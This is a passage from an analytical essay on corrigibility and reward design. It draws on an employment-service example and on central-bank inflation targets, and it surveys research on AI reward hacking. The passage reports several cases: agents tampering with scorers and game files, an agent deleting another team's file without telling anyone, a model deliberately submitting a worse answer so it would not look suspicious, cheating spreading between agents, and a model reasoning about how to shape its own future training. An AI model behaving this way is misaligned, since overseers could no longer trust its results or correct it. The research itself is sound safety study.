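The compensation has to be about right. Soares and colleagues prove, for an agent with a shutdown button, that too small a reward for shutting down gives it a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and too large a reward gives it a reason to get the button pressed. The agent might even do harm on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing it. In the employment service, if compensation is below 8 points, the optimizer does better by blocking a reform than by accepting it. Above 12 points, it gains by giving up 2 points to provoke a reform that nobody had planned. Anything in between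 works, but only because lobbying to block or provoke a reform loses the optimizer 2 points. As that loss gets smaller, the safe range shrinks towards exactly 10.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general formula for the payment when an agent moves from an old reward function R to a new one R′:

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most future reward the agent could expect under the old function, and V(R′) is what it does expect under the new one. If the service would also score 47 a year on the better measure, C is 104 − 94, or 10. The formula also works against lobbying. For the 59.4% definition, C is 104 − 118.8, a deduction of 14.8 points, which brings the total for lobbying back down to 154.

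The paper's example is a robot at a concert venue. Its job is to give wristbands to adults at the door, and it later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them. Staff check only one person in a hundred. If the robot maximizes the sum of both rewards, it gives everybody a wristband, for an expected score of 0.99 per guest, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to those who look old enough. With the correction, the robot gains nothing at the door from drinks it will serve later, so it goes back to giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. An employment service is in a similar position if it decides who is "job-ready" and then earns its score from the people it has let in.

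Indifference has several known faults. One is that an agent that does not care whether people correct it will make no effort to keep correction possible. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. Similarly, an indifferent system that wrote scheduling software for local job centres would have no reason to make sure the software could adopt next year's measure.

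An agent that is compensated for being shut down may also "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. Its compensation equals the score it would expect if nobody pressed the shutdown button. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The compensation is then 10, so the agent can expect 10 either way. An employment service under this scheme would have a reason to get its measure reopened in every recession.

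Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the correction is not stable, because an agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting it. The entry *utility indifference* on the forum LessWrong gives another reason to be suspicious of a similar formula, which subtracts the value of the new goal: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still described designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

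Full indifference may not be desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual rule that an agent must not cause people to request its shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Likewise, an employment service that finds its measure is harming clients should be able to tell the legislature, though this also lets it ask for an easier measure.

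### Making refusal free and then unrewarding

A newer design starts by giving the agent permission to refuse. Rubi Hudson's idea is that an agent that can turn down a new goal at no cost has no reason to spend effort on preventing anyone from proposing it. The design then makes refusing slightly worse than accepting. As Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets it out, the reward for an action a is

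Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts changes, and Q(a, refuse) if it does not.

Q(a, refuse) is the total the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a and refuses all changes, and δ is a small bonus for accepting changes. For the employment service, the reward before the bonus is 156 for honest work and 154 for any campaign, so the best choice is to work honestly and accept changes. The agent receives this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so nothing it later does to its goal or scoring can affect the reward.

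This seems to contradict *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which proves that no single reward stream can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria when the agent can rewire its own rewards. The criteria require the agent to shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the request, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job. But the proof covers agents that add up rewards over the future, whereas Hudson's agent considers only the reward for its present action, which includes a prediction about the future. The design also has some experimental support. Language models told to pursue the transformed goal disabled a monitor in 1% of cases, compared with 73% with the original goal.

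Its limits are partly practical. The agent must lose at least a little by disrupting the channel for changes, or it has no reason to leave the channel alone. It may also block a change by accident, or do serious damage before anybody asks for one. For an institution, the more important limit is that an agent that accepts every change sent through the official channel will also accept a bad one. Hudson warns that someone could use the channel to redirect an AI system from the public good to private interests, and says that people must decide with care which channels count, who may use them and what changes they may make. A perfectly corrigible system at the employment service would accept the 59.4% definition as readily as the better measure from a manager who had the password.

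*The Law of Stop* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the law on halting AI systems. It argues that regulation should rely on permissions and outside controls that do not need the agent's cooperation, because no mechanism inside an agent can yet guarantee that it will stop.

### Learning the objective from someone else

An agent could also treat its objective as something to learn. It would then have a reason to welcome information about what people want, as long as it cannot choose the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if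 asking her carries a penalty of 1, which leaves a score of 9.

They call such a process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers. They prove that relabelling the reward functions of any riggable process can produce one in which the agent picks an option that is worse by every reward function it might learn. The standard agent at the employment service picked such an option when it lobbied, because lobbying scored worse under both the old definition and the new one.

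An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward, because losing is much easier than winning.

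The stronger property is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. Here the answer depends on facts about the world that the agent can discover but cannot alter. If μ stands for a possible world and h for everything the agent has seen and done, the probability of a reward function R is the sum, over all possible worlds, of

P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can change the second term, its beliefs about which world it is in, but not the first term, which function is right in that world. For instance, if both parents are sure to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

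Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent learned never to ask, because half of the banker's reward still counted until it did. It went for the money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure, although its true score was −0.1. An employment service that suspects a review will recommend a harder measure has the same reason to delay commissioning the review.

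They offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable and illustrate it with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody *will* write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that somebody *would have written* had the agent never been switched on, it achieves nothing by tampering with the envelope. An employment service built on this principle would pursue the definition that the legislature would have chosen without any briefing from the service.

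But nobody can observe that legislature, so the agent has to predict what the legislature would have done. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may then ignore a real correction because people would not have made it in the imagined case. An agent that instead learns directly what people intend can dismiss a sound correction as uninformative if its model of how people give instructions is wrong. It might also press people for answers more forcefully than they would like.

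Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one needs rigorous work in advance. This is a serious problem for anyone writing an amendment rule, because a legislature wants such a rule precisely because it cannot settle everything in advance. The best it can do is make rigging harder, for instance by not letting the employment service choose which panel of experts defines "job-ready".

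### When the optimizer changes the people who judge it

A system that deals with people every day can change what they want. Suppose a trained nurse asks the employment service for a hospital job. Over six months, its messages persuade her that cleaning work is the most she can hope for, and she ends up pleased with a cleaning job. The service failed her if we judge it by what she wanted at the start, but did well if we judge it by what she wanted at the end.

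Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person's preferences as a reward function that the AI system's actions can alter. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates seeing them at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. If the system scores each round by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him the theories for three rounds scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best plan is to convert him, even though he objected at the start. The researchers examine eight ways to decide whose preferences should count, and from what time, and find a flaw in each.

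| Preferences that decide | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Those at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those at the start | Can lock people into old wishes or make them miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
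| Those at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Those now, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Inaction may be the only option that passes |

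A shorter planning horizon helps in some cases. At the employment service, lobbying loses 2 points in the first year and gains points only afterwards, so a system that planned one year at a time would not lobby. But it would also ignore anything else that took two years to show a benefit, including training courses. Clickbait brings an immediate gain and a later loss of trust, so a system needs a longer horizon to learn to avoid it.

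The same problem can also arise in the legislature. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to groups, with the changing function representing a group's combined preferences. Suppose the service's AI system writes the quarterly briefings on unemployment and, for two years, emphasizes clients with little prospect of work. Legislators may come to believe sincerely that the measure should exclude these clients. They would then vote freely for the 59.4% definition, and a rule that required only the legislature's consent would allow the change.

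The last answer in the table would block this amendment, since it scores lower than honest work under the old definition. But it would also block the better measure, which scores 146 against 156 under that definition. Requiring every change to satisfy both the old and new objectives protects bad objectives as well as good ones. Some decision-making body has to judge that the old measure was mistaken, and it should not base that judgment entirely on the optimizer's briefings.

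### How far the analogy with managers goes

Much of this applies to people too. Managers whose pay depends on next year's definition have the standard agent's reason to seek an easy one. Staff who have spent ten years building a service around one measure may defend it in good faith for the current-function agent's reason, because the new measure looks like a decline by the standard they have learned to work to. A legislature might compensate them by promising not to cut the service's budget in the year a new measure lowers its score. If the promise is too generous, managers will often claim that a new measure is needed.

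The designs carry over less well than the motives. A programmer can try to build a system that plans as though its function will never change, but a manager reads the newspaper and knows when an election is due. Nobody can write down a manager's reward function either, so nobody can work out the exact payment that would make her indifferent. What she cares about probably includes her salary, her reputation and her clients, and the official measure is only one influence on these. This makes people harder to model, but also safer in one respect. A manager may refuse to lobby for a definition she thinks dishonest even when it would pay, whereas the agents in these proofs have no such scruple unless somebody puts it into the reward. (Contracts can change what managers gain from an easy target, but that is a separate subject.)

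The analogy can also mislead about AI systems. Everitt and colleagues analyse what a reward function gives an agent reason to do, but not whether training produces a system that pursues that reward. A real system may have learned to pursue something else, and then removing the incentive from the reward function would not reliably remove the behaviour.

Most of the papers also consider one agent at a time, but an AI-assisted employment service contains several optimizers with different interests. Its software might have no preference about how "job-ready" is defined, while the managers who ask it to draft proposals care a great deal.

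## What AI systems have done when they could affect their own reward

Even when cheating would increase a system's reward, training may produce a system that doesn't cheat. Researchers test this by giving AI models tasks in which cheating is possible and counting how often they cheat. Most of these models are language models working as agents, which can run programs, edit files and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

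The kind of cheating matters to an institution. Software at an employment service *exploits a flawed measure* if it puts clients into jobs that end the day after placements are counted. It *alters the reward or its inputs* if it records placements that never happened or edits the file that defines "job-ready". It *tries to influence its future training* if it behaves differently in a trial because it expects the supplier to retrain it on the results. Researchers have seen many cases of the first kind, a fair number of the second and only isolated signs of the third.

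### Exploiting a flawed measure

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the model behind it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which agents cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates below are for eight of the 20 models. Those for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report by InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

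| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Anyone who measured only free space would have called the run a success. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, so its cheating rates include both exploiting the scorer and altering it.

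The employment service can't assume that its models would cheat at the rates in the table, because its work may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. But a supplier that replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash would install a model that cheated almost eight times as often on this test. The swap would change no label, weight or threshold, so a service that reviewed only those would classify it as tuning and allow it.

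How often models tried to cheat showed no clear trend with capability in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI asks models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system within stated rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions. AISI tested only five models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so it could easily have missed a modest trend.

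A setup error by AISI made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. This is a single case, but a legislature that sets a target nobody can reach honestly should probably expect more cheating.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has reported reward hacking since 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about tests it was not supposed to see, and METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. OpenAI's newer models are now at the top of Gray Swan's table. This is weak evidence of improvement because METR's and Gray Swan's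 tests differ, but a service has good reason to re-test whenever its supplier changes models.

Cheating can greatly inflate the pass rate of AI models on a test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating.

In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, a language model decided simulated bank cases under a written policy and could defer difficult ones to a human reviewer. In 27% of its deferrals, it met the policy's wording but told the reviewer nothing useful, for example by recommending further review because the case was complex. Adding fixed rules outside the model cut the share to 7%.

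That improvement is smaller than it looks. The fixed rules handled about a third of the cases instead of the model, and their deferrals automatically got full marks because the templates contained exactly what the scoring required. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were empty. The 27% figure is also based on a small number of deferrals. A bank that adopted the empty-deferral rate as a target could meet it by improving its templates.

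### How cheating spreads

An institution may run hundreds of agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated.

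Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when the label was "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

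Suppose the software in one job centre learns to count one-day trial shifts as placements, and an auditor strikes out the entries. If the software in the other centres can still read the rejected records, it may learn the same trick from them.

### Altering the score or the record behind it

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a safety organisation, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but it interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, including by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Editing the board is input tampering because it leaves the rules of chess unchanged.

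In a self-improving agent, tampering of this sort can last much longer than one game, because later versions inherit it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines agents that rewrite their own *harness*, the software that runs a language model on tasks, scores it and records the results. These agents go through many rounds of changes and keep the versions that score best. Earlier studies, including *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), dealt with models that tampered within a single task.

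Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor examine the published records of five systems. The auditor reported at least one problem in 18.3% to 84.6% of rounds, depending on the system. In the two systems that ran for longest, some problems from the first ten rounds remained after 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents in those two systems had an average of 5.2 and 3.5 problems.

These rates could be too high or too low. In a trial with planted examples, the auditor found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The harmless edits in the trial closely imitated tampering, though, so ordinary ones probably cause fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues also define tampering without regard to intent or benefit, so their count includes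 careless record-keeping that would not have raised anybody's score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that was allowed to edit its own judge, a language model that rated software from 1 to 5. The optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores based on those of human experts. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and another program filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the placeholder.

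Nobody had forbidden this change. Rewriting the guide was the optimizer's job, so it is hard to call it tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition. A German employment office with the power to redefine "placement" would have been in the same position.

Wahi saw other failures while using such systems to review contracts and legal compliance. Agents that found a stored copy of the answers scored 100% when their true ability was 68%. In another case, faulty data reversed a human reviewer's decision, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match the faulty data. Wahi now plants cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a warning. An employment service could do the same with an invented client whom no employer could have hired.

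This is an engineer's account of a few systems, with between nine and 100 cases in each test, so it can't establish how common these failures are. It does show that an optimizer can damage an objective just by keeping whatever changes improve the score, without any sign of wanting an easier objective.

### When training teaches a model to please its grader

An AI system that cheats may have learned a trick that happened to work, or it may be working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second behaviour *reward-seeking* and found a way to measure it. The difference matters because a reward-seeking system will change its behaviour whenever its estimate of what the grader rewards changes.

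Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the job unfinished. If a model acts on what its developers want, it should follow the leadership's preference in both cases.

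A model from late in the training of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a model from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Neither model had received safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiments covered only coding tasks.

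Everitt and colleagues left open whether training produces a system that pursues its reward, and this is good evidence that it sometimes does. If an employment service used such a system, the system might keep careful records for as long as it predicted that auditors would check them. If a press report then revealed that auditors checked only jobs in large firms, its records of jobs in small firms could suddenly get worse.

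Training a model to cheat can affect how it behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's influence on its choices was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a November 2025 Anthropic study they cite, by MacDiarmid and others, models that had learned to cheat in training misbehaved more on unrelated prompts. InternetUA describes a similar result from Anthropic in August 2026. Developers can partly remedy this by telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from what people want.

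Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic once caught a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

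### Acting with future training in mind

There is much less evidence that models try to steer their own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes records of routine tests in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For instance, it considered that developers might train on what it did, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to reason this way, and the tests did not mention training.

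GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well in training to avoid correction and pursuing those goals afterwards. A current-function agent has the same motive to resist a better measure.

The observations come from one model, which only occasionally reasons about how it might affect its training. They don't show that models already control what they become, since a model can think about affecting its training without managing to do so. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. They urge developers who find it during training to disclose it publicly.

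A more ordinary worry for a public institution is that its AI system will argue for an easier target in a briefing. The experiments described here measure what models do to tests, files and records. They don't establish how a model would behave if it could ask a legislature for a different target, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that a system's advice about its own objective is sound.

### Do the tests exaggerate?

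A sceptic can reasonably object that much of this behaviour comes from how researchers design their tests. They leave an obvious loophole or ask the model to win an unwinnable game, and the model may take the task for a puzzle in which any solution is allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have described their cheating as permitted because they genuinely misunderstood. Earlier checks of ordinary test records also found far less cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the American standards agency, found it in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a cybersecurity test, though NIST cautions that its reviewers may have missed cases.

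Kouremetis tested part of this objection by telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. This suggests that the sceptic is largely right about models without instructions. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. A service should forbid its software to falsify placements, but still check the records.

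Better design also addresses some of the criticism. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does not mention evaluation or monitoring in its instructions, and it lets agents come across flaws in the scoring while doing normal work. This removes an obvious hint that the model is being tested, though the model may still detect it.

A model can look better than it is if it guesses that it is being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate in tests may be a poor guide to how a model that recognises tests behaves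 at work. OpenAI has had trouble establishing whether its models think they are in a test, because some of them reason about it so elaborately.

Public complaints suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 such complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

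*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn partly from capability tests, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five cases, an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is a strong argument for the employment service to keep full logs of its software's actions where the software cannot edit them, and to pay somebody to read them.

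## Who sets the target: what central banks show

Reading the logs can catch software that breaks its instructions, but somebody still has to decide what the instructions should be. Central banks, the public bodies that set a country's basic interest rate, have the best-documented record of that kind of decision. Most rich countries judge their central bank mainly by one published figure, the inflation rate, which is how much consumer prices have risen over the past year. The experts who run the bank usually know more about inflation than the ministers who appoint them, and countries have tried several ways of deciding who may change the inflation target.

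When a central bank raises its interest rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. For a while, fewer people have jobs. Setting an inflation target is therefore partly a decision about how much unemployment to accept to reach it, so politicians have good reason to care who sets the target.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguish two kinds of freedom. A bank with *goal independence* decides for itself what to aim for. It could, for example, put steady output ahead of steady prices. A bank with *instrument independence* decides how to reach a goal, whoever chose it. In 1994 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its goal and left the method to the Bank. A bank ordered to make the money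 supply grow at a certain rate would have neither freedom, though Debelle and Fischer acknowledge in a footnote that somebody would still have to make technical decisions about how to hit that rate.

The employment service is supposed to have only instrument independence. The legislature chose 60%, and the service decides how to spread its caseworkers' time. When managers redefine "job-ready" by memo, they set part of the goal themselves.

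The statutes and treaties that govern central banks tend to set a goal of "price stability" or something like it, without a number. Whoever turns that phrase into a specific target, such as 2% on a particular price index, has most of the practical power over the goal. A minister now sets the target in Britain and New Zealand, the government and the central bank set it together in Canada, and the central bank sets it alone in the euro area and the United States.

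### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

The usual argument for taking control of interest rates away from ministers is that they are tempted to cut rates to raise employment, but people come to expect this, so inflation rises without the gain in jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott started this line of work in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983.

Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation turns out as people expected. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, because workers agreed their wages in advance and rising prices have made them cheaper to employ. The government would like 2% inflation and 4% unemployment, and it wants to keep its loss as small as possible:

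L = (π − 2)² + (u − 4)²,

where π is inflation and u is unemployment, both in per cent. If everybody expects 2% and the government delivers 2%, unemployment is 6% and the loss is 4. But the government can do better than that in the first year.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation that minimizes the loss | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 2 |
| 3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 4.5 |
| 3.5% | 3.75% | 5.75% | 6.1 |
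| 4% | 4% | 6% | 8 |

The first surprise halves the loss. Workers then ask for higher wages, so the next surprise starts from a higher rate and achieves less. The process stops at 4%, where a further surprise would increase the loss. Unemployment is back at 6%, inflation is twice what anybody wanted, and the loss is double what it would have been if the government had kept to 2%. Economists call the extra two points of inflation the *inflation bias*. If workers understand the government's temptation from the start, they expect 4% immediately and the loss never falls.

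Don Brash, then Governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, explained this more plainly to an audience of employers. He said the short-term gain comes from "tricking working New Zealanders" into accepting a cut in real wages, and ends when they notice (Brash, 1997, *Dr. Brash explains the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's new inflation target*).

The bias in the example arises because the government wants 4% unemployment, which the economy cannot sustain. A body content with 6% would choose 2% inflation and keep it there. So a government can avoid this bias by giving control of the interest rate to people who have a fixed target and nothing to gain from a boom before an election.

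Another solution is a fixed rule. Debelle and Fischer point out that the theory began as a case for one, and that a technical institute could apply it without any independence. But no rule can anticipate every shock. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and letting that person use judgment. However, such a banker will do too little for employment when a shock hits, and one who cares only about inflation will do much too little.

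Debelle and Fischer thought Germany might have made its central bank, the Bundesbank, too independent. Economists expected the bank's reputation for independence to help it reduce inflation with less lost output. In the early 1980s, however, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of a year's GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, compared with 1.8% in the United States. Across the industrialized countries they examined, those with more independent central banks tended to lose more output in recessions.

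In their model, how much a central bank should dislike inflation depends on how much society dislikes inflation and how much it values output. An economist can estimate how much output would be lost by reducing inflation, but whether the reduction is worth that loss depends on what people want. They therefore concluded that elected politicians should set the goal and the bank should choose the means and answer for the results.

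The evidence that this works is respectable but not overwhelming. In rich countries, central bank independence has tended to accompany low inflation, though Debelle and Fischer warned that a public that hates inflation might cause both. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017), Debelle reported that the correlation still held after 20 more years of data. He conceded, however, that the case for advanced economies "mostly relies on assertion, rather than empirical proof". His best example is Britain between 2010 and 2012, when inflation stayed above target for about two years but inflation expectations barely moved. He thinks it mattered that nobody raised the target to match actual inflation.

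A government that can raise the inflation target whenever it wants a boom still effectively controls the interest rate. Separating the choice of target from the setting of interest rates is only worthwhile if governments rarely change the target.

### Britain: a minister sets the number

The Bank of England Act requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, specifies what counts as price stability and what the government's economic policy is, as in HM Treasury's *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (2004). If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor has to write the Chancellor an open letter explaining why, what the Bank will do and how long it will take.

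In 2003 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, changed both the level and the measure of the Bank of England's inflation target, from 2.5% on an index called RPIX to 2% on the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). The European Union had designed the CPI for comparing countries, and it left out most of the costs of owning a home. On the day of the change, RPIX inflation was 2.7% and CPI inflation was 1.4%, according to The Independent's *New inflation target could halt interest rate increases*. The switch moved inflation from 0.2 points above target to 0.6 points below it without any change in prices.

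HM Treasury's *The New Inflation Target* (2003) puts the gap between the two inflation measures at 1.3 points that October, but the target fell by only half a point. At that gap, an equally strict target would have been 1.2%. The Treasury defended the change by arguing that house prices had temporarily widened the gap, which it expected to shrink to half a point within two years.

The Bank had not asked for the switch. Its Governor, Mervyn King, said that August that the Bank had advised against switching in the spring because the gap was so wide, and that the change could look like "moving the goalposts" (Thornton, 2003, *Bank clash with Brown on inflation*). In January, he said that the switch was unlikely to affect interest rates much in the near future (King, 2004, *The New Inflation Target*). But he also noted that the gap had averaged about three quarters of a point over 15 years, so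 one could argue that the target had become slightly easier permanently.

A minister's answer in Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, says that inflation had never been more than a point from the old target since 1997. The government also had a reasonable case that the CPI was the better index, and Hansard (2003) records another minister telling the Commons in October that King accepted this. It would therefore be unfair to call the change a politician's escape from a failed target. The change probably loosened the target by about a quarter of a point in the long run and by more at first. The episode is useful because anyone could work this out from the gap, the forecast and the reasoning that the Treasury had published on the day.

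Ten years later, the government reviewed the whole framework and reaffirmed the 2% target, according to HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit 2013* (2013). The review came shortly after the long overshoot Debelle describes, so a minister who could have excused the Bank chose not to.

### New Zealand: a contract with the Governor

New Zealand was the first country to adopt a formal inflation target, and it has changed its target more often than most. Under a law passed in 1989, the finance minister and the Governor of the Reserve Bank signed a *policy targets agreement*. The first, in 1990, required inflation between 0% and 2% by the end of 1992, and the Bank met the target a year early. The government could dismiss the Governor for inadequate performance.

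Brash (2000) acknowledges in *Inflation targeting in New Zealand, 1988 to 2000* that inflation was slightly above the 2% ceiling throughout 1996. In December, when it stood at 2.4%, a new coalition government widened the range to 0–3%, which brought that rate within the target. Brash had preferred 0–2%, though he thought a wider range might have some advantages and expected to miss it less often. The two largest parties had both campaigned for a midpoint of 1%, so voters had not in any obvious sense chosen the new midpoint of 1.5%, which came from a coalition deal with a smaller party, New Zealand First. Its leader, Winston Peters, later said that Brash had kept choking off growth with the zeal of "an economic puritan", according to Scoop's *One small step for Cullen and Bollard*.

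The next change shows how a contract can go wrong. In April 2002 Brash resigned to stand for the opposition, which infuriated the government. The law required the minister to agree targets with the next Governor before appointing one, so the other party to the contract was now someone who wanted the job. Brash (2002), in *Don't change the Policy Targets Agreement*, said he saw no reason for a change, but he was no longer a party to the contract.

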